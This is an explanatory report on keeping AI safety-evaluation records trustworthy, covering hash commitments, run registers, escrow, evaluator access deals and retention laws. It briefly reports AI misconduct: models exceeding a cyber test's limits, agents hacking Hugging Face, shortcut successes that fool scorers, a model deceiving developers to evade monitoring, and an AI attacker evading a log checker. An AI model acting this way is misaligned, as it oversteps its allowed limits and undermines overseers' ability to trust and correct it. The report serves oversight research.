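Dai and colleagues' remedy is to keep a second log outside the harness. It records everything that passes between the harness and the model, the processes that run and the files that change. A program then compares the two logs. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of 84 unaltered records, each time for replies that SWE-agent had dropped, so none of these was a false alarm.

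The method has some limitations. An AI attacker that knew the rules got past the program 35 times out of 35 by repeating a genuine sentence from the record, until the researchers changed one line of code. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to tests that run for hours. The second log also took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though the researchers put the minimum at 1.08 times.

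A commitment also can't show that the scorer was right. If 12 of the 60 successes were shortcuts, the hash of the 60 verdicts is still valid. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence about which program ran, but a plain hash can't.

The hash tree also cannot show that the developer left nothing out. It proves that transcript 3 is in the published set, but the developer could have withheld a second set. This can matter a great deal when results vary by chance. A model with an independent 40% chance of solving each of the 200 tasks would score below the 35% threshold in only about 6% of runs. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run falls below the threshold is about 28%. The developer could then publish only that run, with a valid set of hashes.

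### Registering every run before it starts

To find a missing run, a reader needs a list of runs that was made before the results existed. The developer can create this list by entering each run in an append-only register before the run starts, along with its checkpoint, task version, harness, number of attempts, scorer and purpose. The developer can enter a hash of any details that are secret. An independent service timestamps the entry. When the run ends, the developer adds the outcome, even if the run crashed or someone stopped it. Readers can then compare the register with the published results and ask about any missing runs.

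*Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a finance system in which a language model proposes ideas and fixed code tests them. The system adds every trial and crash to a hash chain, and it halts if anyone removes or reorders an entry. For some tests, before the data exist, it also registers the code that will compute the verdict, and it judges each of these tests only once.

People can leave runs out of any register. A developer with its own computers and its own copy of the tasks can always try them privately first. Registration is therefore much stronger when a run can't start without it, for example because an outside evaluator holds the tasks and releases them only after the run is registered.

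*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap runs make registration more necessary. The arithmetic above supports this, since the cheaper a run is, the easier it is to do five and publish one. The paper is answering an argument by Horton and colleagues that registration works in other fields because experiments there are expensive, which already discourages people from trying one version after another. They see little benefit in registration when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Fixed plans might also discourage unexpected discoveries, which may be the most important ones in a safety test. A register of runs needn't have that effect, because the developer can enter a run as exploratory.

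Existing standards are less strict. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require preregistration of experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those interpretations publicly or with a credible third party. These disclosures make it harder to change the threshold afterwards, but a developer could meet the standard while reporting only one of its five runs.

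Bronder's study of how Claude Opus 5 responds to false information illustrates how much a full list of runs can add. Bronder searched the project's files for every trace of contact with the model's provider and disclosed 20 runs, including failures and an empty pilot. Only three supplied the main results. In one of the others, the provider's safety filter blocked 34 of 36 conversations. But the search could find only runs whose files still existed, and readers can't check the list because the archive is private.

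Registered plans can change for good reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of evaluation rules, logged 147 amendments to its registered plan and kept every negative result. With that many amendments, a reader has to check whether each one came before or after the result it affects.

Researchers who do keep to a registered rule may have to give up findings. Dai and colleagues audited ten properties of the 16 frameworks and registered in advance that human annotators should agree with the AI auditor at least 80% of the time. The annotators agreed on 26 of the 33 judgments they checked, one fewer than the rule required. The researchers reported the missing outside record, which was not in that sample, and made no claims about the other nine properties.

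### The rule for financial auditors

Financial auditors in the United States already work under a rule about changing old records. The rule comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress established to oversee audits of public companies. PCAOB's *AS 1215* covers auditors' working papers, the documents behind an audit report. An audit firm must assemble a complete and final set within 14 days of releasing its report. After that deadline, it may not delete or discard anything, and any paper it adds must show the date, who prepared it and the reason for adding it.

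The deadline used to be 45 days. Bramwell explains in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter deadline leaves less opportunity for improper changes. Electronic files have also made it faster to assemble the documentation. The new deadline applies to the largest firms for fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2024, and to all other firms for those that began on or after December 15, 2025. A smaller firm auditing a company that uses the calendar year must first meet it for the 2026 accounts.

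The firm must keep the papers for seven years from the report's release, or longer if the law requires it. An appendix to the original version of PCAOB's *AS 1215* traces the seven-year minimum to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. PCAOB (2026) announced in September that it was cutting a separate retention period, for firms' quality-control records, from seven years to five, but that change still needs the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

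AI developers could adopt the same closing rule, whatever retention period the law sets for them. The 14 days could start when the developer releases the system card. If the developer later fixed its scorer, it would add the new verdicts beside the old ones, with a name, a date and a reason. Inspect users can already do this by saving the corrected log as a new file. The rule alone can't prevent someone from editing a file, so developers would also need write-once storage, or at least a timestamped hash from the closing date.

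The auditors' rule also requires the papers to include significant information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions. The firm must keep the papers for seven years even if it abandons the audit halfway or never issues a report. An equivalent rule for AI tests would cover a run that crashed on task 150 and a run that the developer stopped because the early results looked bad.

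## Who holds the records and who may read them

An audit firm keeps its own working papers, so the company it audited can't remove pages from them. When a developer tests its own model, no outside party holds the records, and bringing in an evaluator doesn't guarantee that one will. The evaluator may have to work on the developer's computers and leave the files there, or it may hold the files but need permission to publish anything from them. Control of the records therefore depends on where the files are and what the contract lets each party do with them.

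### Four arrangements

The table applies four arrangements to the invented test of 200 hacking tasks. Versions of the first three exist, and the fourth is a proposal borrowed from software contracts.

| Who keeps the records | Who can re-score | Who can block publication | Who can delete | Who can be compelled to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps everything | The developer, and anyone it admits | The developer | The developer, unless a law or contract forbids it | The developer |
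| The evaluator keeps its own transcripts | The evaluator | The developer, if the contract requires its approval | The evaluator, and the contract may oblige it to | The evaluator, and the developer for anything it logged |
| A government institute keeps them | The institute | The institute, and the developer if their agreement allows | The institute, within public-records law | The institute, through courts, legislators and freedom-of-information requests |
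| A neutral holder keeps a sealed copy | Nobody until it is opened, then whoever the agreement names | Neither party alone, if the agreement is well drafted | The holder | The holder, though it may have only encrypted files |

When the developer keeps all the records, outsiders can re-score them only with its permission. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to work on roughly these terms inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may review many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, using devices that OpenAI provides. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

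An evaluator that runs its own tests receives the model's answers directly, so it can re-score them without asking anyone, provided its contract lets it keep the files. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, and directly received both the answers and the model's raw reasoning. Such an evaluator may still need the developer's approval to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. The developer also writes its own system card. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant".

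A government institute doesn't sell models, and it must follow public-records rules. In Britain and the United States, anyone can request its documents under freedom-of-information law, but exemptions for trade secrets and national security may cover most of a cyber transcript. An institute can also know more about a test than the developer does. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test and found that models from two developers had gone beyond the test's limits. It told OpenAI on August 3, according to OpenAI (2026), whose public account of its model's behavior relies on the institute's findings.

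The sealed copy works like software escrow. A company that buys critical software sometimes has the supplier deposit the source code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes out of business. For an AI test, the agent doesn't need to be able to read the transcripts alone. The evaluator could encrypt them and split the key into three parts, one each for the developer, the evaluator and the agent, with any two parts enough to open the file. The developer couldn't block a re-scoring, because the evaluator and the agent could open the file without the developer. But the developer and the agent could also open it together and see the evaluator's private questions, so the contract has to limit when the agent may use its part.

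A developer that deposits its transcripts a week after the test has had a week to edit them, so the harness should send each transcript to the agent as soon as the attempt ends.

Transluce's agreement contains something similar to a sealed copy. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. But these findings are not transcripts and may not be enough for re-scoring. The committee is also part of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is not neutral in the way an escrow agent would be.

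### What a full transcript gives away

A single transcript can contain both sides' secrets. The evaluator's private question is at the top, and the model's raw reasoning, which the developer may want to hide, comes below it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict with sets. Let P(M) be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R(E) the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P(E) and R(M) are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a privacy problem if P(M) and R(E) overlap, or if P(E) and R(M) do:

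P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ or P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

An outside evaluator and a developer may each need material that the other wants to keep private. Suppose an outside evaluator had written the 200 hacking tasks. The evaluator would need the model's raw reasoning to tell a refusal from a lack of skill, and the developer would need the tasks to check whether a recorded success was really a shortcut.

Evaluators need to know which checkpoint they tested, but a developer may worry that a detailed version name would reveal how it built the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary identifier, which ties the result to one version without revealing anything else.

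The evaluator's questions are harder to protect. Every question sent through an API passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can log it and later train on it. Bucknall and colleagues say that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, rather than the fully held-out set, because of this risk. Sharing the finished transcripts also exposes the questions, even if the developer logged nothing during the test.

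Developers can reassure evaluators by guaranteeing not to log their tests, and OpenAI has offered outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". Another option is a system that prevents the developer from seeing the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of such a system, about which Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

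The second method is stronger because an evaluator can't easily check whether a developer has kept its promise. But with either method, the developer can't watch for misuse or accidents while outsiders run a model with reduced safeguards. In the British incident, the institute's own monitoring detected the problem. If a developer keeps no logs, an evaluator with weaker monitoring might be the only party able to notice a problem, and might miss it.

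Hazardous content calls for different restrictions, because the developer and the evaluator may both be entitled to read the transcript and the danger is that others will read it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the NAAIMES network, distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For a test about biological or cyber weapons, the evaluator might tell the public how it built and validated the questions, perhaps with a few synthetic examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the questions themselves. For jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, the developer needs the working method to fix the weakness, but the public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker.

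Technical details that look harmless can reveal a model's secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, can reveal the model's size and parts of its design. A developer may therefore want to remove them from an evaluator's copy, but the evaluator would then need more runs to get an equally precise score.

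User data is less common in these records because most ability tests use invented tasks. It can appear when evaluators study how a model behaves in real use or replay real conversations. Privacy law may then require the developer to delete information that the evaluator wants it to keep. Removing names before archiving the files avoids some of these conflicts, but the cleaned files will no longer match any hashes the developer has already published.

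### FrontierMath: when the developer owns the test

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how ownership can complicate custody. The research group Epoch AI built it from hundreds of unpublished problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch did not mention the funding when it first announced the benchmark in November 2024, but disclosed it in December, around the time OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

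In January 2025 Epoch said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, had access to most of the statements and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was preparing a hold-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. A harder tier of about 50 problems was added later in 2025, and Epoch held back 20 of them. These terms applied at the end of 2025.

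A hold-out set lets the evaluator compare the model's score on problems the developer has seen with its score on problems the developer hasn't seen. A large difference suggests that the model has learned particular answers. Small differences are harder to interpret because they can arise by chance. If a model's true success rate is 30% on both 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 points. With 30 shared problems and 20 held-out ones, the gap could reach about 26 points. The NAAIMES guidance on sharing information recommends giving the hold-out role to impartial third parties, and warns that only withholding a large share of the questions will substantially reduce the risk.

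Withholding only the solutions also protects less than withholding the problems, because a developer with the problems could have its own staff or models solve them. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this, but the promise not to train on the problems was verbal, and outsiders cannot check whether it was kept.

### The METR and Redwood pilot inside OpenAI

The most detailed recent example of access inside a developer comes from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026, to examine the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

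OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The public got a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

Both sides had reasons to accept these terms. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The pilot was meant partly to show what deep access to a company's internal systems could look like. METR and Redwood said it was not meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report. OpenAI said the pilot had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape its future work with evaluators. METR and Redwood expected greater transparency in later evaluations.

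The ban on disclosing redactions is hard to justify on security grounds, because an evaluator can state that a developer removed something important without revealing what it was. METR had been able to do almost exactly this in a separate investigation, also with a Redwood researcher, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigation's statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the post explicitly noted. That one sentence gives away no trade secrets but lets readers judge how far to trust the rest.

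OpenAI's next agreements were more open on this point. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company published principles for outside assessments in September 2026. Under these principles, developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential.

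*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's detailed terms. They let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce may also report whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may never see those results if OpenAI never releases the model.

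Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects readers from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which leads become public evidence.

Critics wanted assessors to have more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, but Transluce said its access did not meet that description. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for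 embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property ground could cover much of an evaluation record.

These disputes are mostly about what evaluators can see during their visit, and there has been less attention to what happens to the records afterwards. Transluce's announcement, for example, covers access, payment, staff, redaction and disputes, but has no term on who keeps its transcripts after the six weeks or for how long.

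### How much evaluators should receive

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body of the large AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors have strict data-handling protocols, confidentiality agreements and access controls, and that they show they can handle sensitive material before they receive any.

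The Forum also notes that a rerun needs a near-identical model and full documentation, which are often difficult to provide, and that exact reproduction may be impossible if it would reveal company secrets.

Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers may miss a dangerous ability, and that one with too little time may overestimate it. They consider leaks unlikely and argue that companies can manage the risk with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, secure file transfers, nondisclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. They also want evaluators to keep access to older models after newer ones replace them, so that someone can repeat a test later.

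Despite their different emphases, the Forum and Charnock and colleagues both recommend confidentiality agreements and limiting each person's access to what their work requires. They differ over what to do when it's unclear whether an evaluator needs a particular log. Under the Forum's approach, an evaluator who can't show in advance why it needs the log may not get it. Charnock and colleagues would provide more and rely on controls to prevent misuse. Their approach seems better suited to checking old results, because a reviewer often can't tell which transcripts matter until after reading them. But they support it with an argument and examples from other fields, and don't measure how the two approaches compare on leaks or missed dangers.

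Bucknall and colleagues add that most work on access protects the developer and neglects the evaluator. For example, a reading room in the developer's office keeps the developer's files safe but may expose the evaluator's questions and methods to the developer.

After the British incident and another at the testing company Irregular, OpenAI announced on August 4, 2026, that it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside cyber testing, and how it sets expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. The announcement set no final rules, and transcript storage was not among the review's topics, so it remains unsettled where logs should be kept. Stricter incident reporting might lead evaluators to hand over more logs, which would make an agreement about private questions more important.

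### The rule in clinical trials

Medicine has faced a similar conflict of interest, because the company that sponsors a drug trial usually wants the drug to succeed. The international standard for running trials, ICH E6, addresses this partly by limiting the sponsor's control of the data. Its current version, E6(R3), adopted in January 2025, requires that the sponsor not have exclusive control of data captured in a trial's data-collection tools. The stated purpose is to prevent undetectable changes. The previous version had a similar rule.

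The rule works because the doctors who run the trial at each hospital, called investigators, keep their own records. If a patient's blood pressure is 160 in the hospital's file and 140 in the sponsor's database, an inspector can compare the two and ask why they differ. Applied to AI, the rule would require someone other than the developer to hold the transcripts, or at least to have access to an independent copy from the moment the test runs.

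The comparison with clinical trials fails in several ways. A hospital already keeps medical records to treat its patients, but no outside party has a reason to record a developer's internal test. Drug regulators can also inspect the hospital and reject a trial's data, whereas many AI evaluations are done under voluntary agreements. And blood-pressure readings are sensitive for the patients but harmless to the public, so a second copy of them creates fewer risks than a second copy of instructions for breaking into a network.

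Clinical trials also have no real equivalent of the evaluator's private questions. The sponsor normally writes the trial's plan, and a drug can't be trained on the test as a model can. An AI custody rule therefore has to keep the developer from having sole control of the records without giving it a copy of every question. A sealed copy of the sensitive transcripts that an independent person may inspect would come closer to meeting both needs than giving each side the full file.

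### What a custody agreement has to settle

The developer and the evaluator should agree on custody of the records before the test, when neither knows whether the result will favor it. The table lists seven clauses for that agreement, with terms that could work if an outside evaluator ran the 200 hacking tasks.

| Clause | What it must settle | A possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns the tasks, transcripts and verdicts | The evaluator owns its tasks and verdicts, and both parties may use the transcripts to check the result |
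| Copies | Who receives a copy, and when | The evaluator gets each transcript as the attempt ends, and a neutral holder gets an encrypted copy |
| Access | Who may read the records, and for what purpose | Named staff only, with a log of each reading and a ban on using the tasks in training |
| Retention | How long the records must survive | Seven years from the system card's release, and longer if a dispute is still open |
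| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and what the evaluator may say about it | Only hazards, trade secrets and personal data, and the evaluator may always disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions |
| Disputes | Who decides when the parties disagree | An outside arbitrator who may read the unredacted record |
| Closure | What happens if either party closes or changes owner | A named successor takes over the evaluator's copy and duties, and the neutral holder's copy remains in place |

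The developer and the evaluator should decide separately who owns the tasks and who owns the transcripts. A developer that owns everything because it paid for the test may be able to demand that the evaluator return or delete its files. If the evaluator owns everything, the developer may have no way to challenge a wrong verdict. A permanent right to use the transcripts to check the results matters more to each side than legal ownership.

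Redaction also stops a transcript from matching its published hash. The parties can avoid this by making each message a separate entry in the hash tree, with its own nonce. The developer can then withhold a message and supply only its hash, and readers can still confirm that the rest is unchanged and see how many messages are missing and where. An agreement should still require someone to keep the complete original, because a withheld message could change the verdict.

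Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a useful starting point for handling disputes. Transluce's staff first take a disagreement to their contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, they can go directly to the committee. But all of these people belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it. An outside arbitrator would be more independent, although the parties would have to find one they both trust with hazardous material.

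The closure clause should cover a sale as well as a bankruptcy. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If a developer bought its evaluator, two supposedly independent copies of the records would have the same owner.

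## What the law requires developers to keep and disclose

A law can bind every large developer, including those that won't agree to a custody contract and those that test their own models and so have nobody to sign one with. But none of the four main sets of rules for the most capable models, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, expressly requires developers to keep the full transcripts of their safety tests. Developers must mostly keep descriptions, or the unredacted originals of documents they published with redactions.

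| Rules | Who must follow them | What the developer must keep, and for how long | Who may see it | Raw transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, for 10 years after the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office, on request | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more if the office asks |
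| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Unredacted originals of redacted documents, for five years | The public sees the redacted version, and no regulator has an express right to the original | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | No |
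| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus the audit report for as long as a frontier model is on offer and five years more | The auditor sees unredacted originals, and the state and the public get a redacted audit report | No duty to keep them, but the auditor may see them if "reasonably necessary" |

### Europe: five samples and a ten-year file

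The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives the details. Companies can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof.

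A signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The office receives all of this unredacted unless national security law prevents it, while the public gets at most a summary.

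Five samples show a regulator what a test looked like, but they are too few to check a score. Suppose 12 of the 200 transcripts in the invented hacking test contain shortcuts. Even if each sample is a full transcript, five random ones would include at least one shortcut only about 27% of the time. The office would need 43 for a 95% chance. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the code puts no time limit on these requests. A rerun would produce different transcripts, so a developer can be sure of meeting the request only if it has kept the originals. This provision comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a transcript archive.

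The ten-year rule in the European Commission's text covers a limited list of records, including a "detailed description" of the evaluations and their results. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the rule more broadly, as covering detailed records of safety and risk management activities. The Commission's text separately requires developers to keep track of key decisions but doesn't state for how long. Developers must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

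The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A developer can show this by, for example, having the evaluation independently reproduced, giving the AI Office enough data and code, or using public tools and standards. These all help with a rerun, but an evaluation could meet this requirement and still fail claim replay, which most of the public evaluations in Qin and Tong's census failed.

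Developers that sign the code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. As a result, an evaluator may hold the only transcripts, and the code doesn't set how long it must keep them because the retention periods bind only the developer. When approved outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

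### California: keeping what was redacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as this report.

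Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute doesn't specify when the five years begin. A bigger limitation is that the duty covers only information the developer removed from a published document. If the invented developer wrote "30%, below our threshold" and redacted nothing, it would not have to keep anything under this rule, including the 200 transcripts, which were never part of the document.

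Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework promised to keep transcripts for seven years, deleting them after two could lead to a penalty. Failing to keep redacted material, however, is not on the statute's list of violations that carry a penalty. A voluntary promise would thus have stronger legal backing than the statute's duty to keep redacted material, which gives developers a reason not to make the promise.

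### What New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to keep information on their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would have had to keep it for as long as they offered the model, plus five years. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

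New York later removed that duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole original article. The new article requires summaries of risk assessments, much as California does, and has no replication requirement. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million. The five-year rule for redacted information also matches California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

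The original duty would not have guaranteed that developers kept transcripts, since a test can be repeated without them. But it set a minimum level of detail, which none of the three state laws now does.

New York could restore some of this detail through regulation. The law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's text, the office may consider further reporting and publication requirements. The examples in the text include information about the aftermath of incidents but not test records.

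### Illinois: auditors who may not be able to keep notes

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

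Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. These could include raw transcripts, for example if the auditor wants to check whether a published summary is misleading. But the audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework, so the auditor could conclude, without re-scoring any tasks, that the developer had complied.

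To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may also limit the auditor's note-taking, copying and retention, and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report, but the law sets no retention period for the auditor's working papers. Financial auditors, by contrast, must keep theirs for seven years. The law does require AI auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These normally call for documentation, so a developer that banned notes might make those standards impossible to meet.

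The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. If the developer doesn't redact that part, readers will learn whether the auditor looked at transcripts. The Illinois General Assembly also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could then compare published figures across models, but recomputing them would still require the underlying verdicts.

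### A grading error found three months after release

Suppose the invented developer publishes its score of 30%, and three months later an engineer finds that the scoring program missed the secret string whenever the model put it in quotation marks. Re-scoring the transcripts adds 15 successes, for a total of 75 out of 200, or 37.5%. That is above the 35% threshold at which the developer had promised extra safeguards.

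| Rules | Duty to correct | Duty to notify | Duty to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time, with a changelog | Give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it | The description of the evaluation, for ten years |
| California | No express duty, but a ban on materially misleading statements | None, unless there was a critical safety incident | Unredacted originals of anything redacted, for five years |
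| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, and from 2028 the auditor may report the problem | As in California, plus any audit report |

The European Commission's code sets the clearest duties. A developer that has signed it must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks, such as a development suggesting that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". The developer must then carry out a full new assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It has five business days to submit the update, counted from when it approves the update internally, even if an engineer found the fault earlier. If the AI Office considers the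 developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 further business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay.

The AI Office might never learn of a smaller error. If the program had missed only four successes, the corrected score would be 32%, and the justification would probably still hold. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months anyway, but not if the model's abilities and behavior have stayed the same, and correcting a score doesn't change them.

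The American laws are less clear about honest mistakes. Transparency reports are due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so correcting a score does not by itself require a new one. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover the original 30%. The developer would find it much harder to defend repeating that figure after the engineer's discovery. The statutes don't specify whether keeping the old system card online counts as making a misleading statement. But if the developer promised extra safeguards at 35% in its framework, it has to keep that promise.

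A grading error is not normally a critical safety incident, since most of the statutory definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. But the developer might have to report the error if it arose because the model deceived the developer to get around its monitoring. This applies only if the test was not designed to provoke such deception and the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for the report, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

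None of the four sets of rules expressly requires the developer to keep the faulty scorer, the old verdicts or the transcripts that revealed the error. Under these rules alone, an American developer could publish the new figure, as some do in voluntary change logs, and delete the evidence for both the old and new figures.

### Whether retention duties lead to thinner records

The usual objection to stricter rules is that records create legal risk for developers. A company's records might show that a model completed an attack during testing and that staff read the transcript before release. If someone later used the model for a similar attack, the victim's lawyers would want those records. A cautious company might therefore keep fewer logs or avoid writing down its doubts about safety.

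The state laws only partly protect developers from having their records used against them in court. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of their AI laws, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules. But all three leave duties under other laws in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and demand the transcripts as evidence. The penalties also give developers a reason to keep thin records, because developers can be penalized for a misleading statement, but none of the three laws lists failing to keep the evidence as a punishable violation.

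Records can also help a developer defend itself. To rely on the good-faith exception, the hypothetical developer would need to show that publishing 30% was reasonable at the time. With the original scorer and transcripts, it could show how it reached the figure and why the quotation-mark fault was easy to miss. Deleting files is also risky, because American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. These reasons for keeping records matter most to a careful developer, since one that ignored clear warnings would still prefer to have no record of them.

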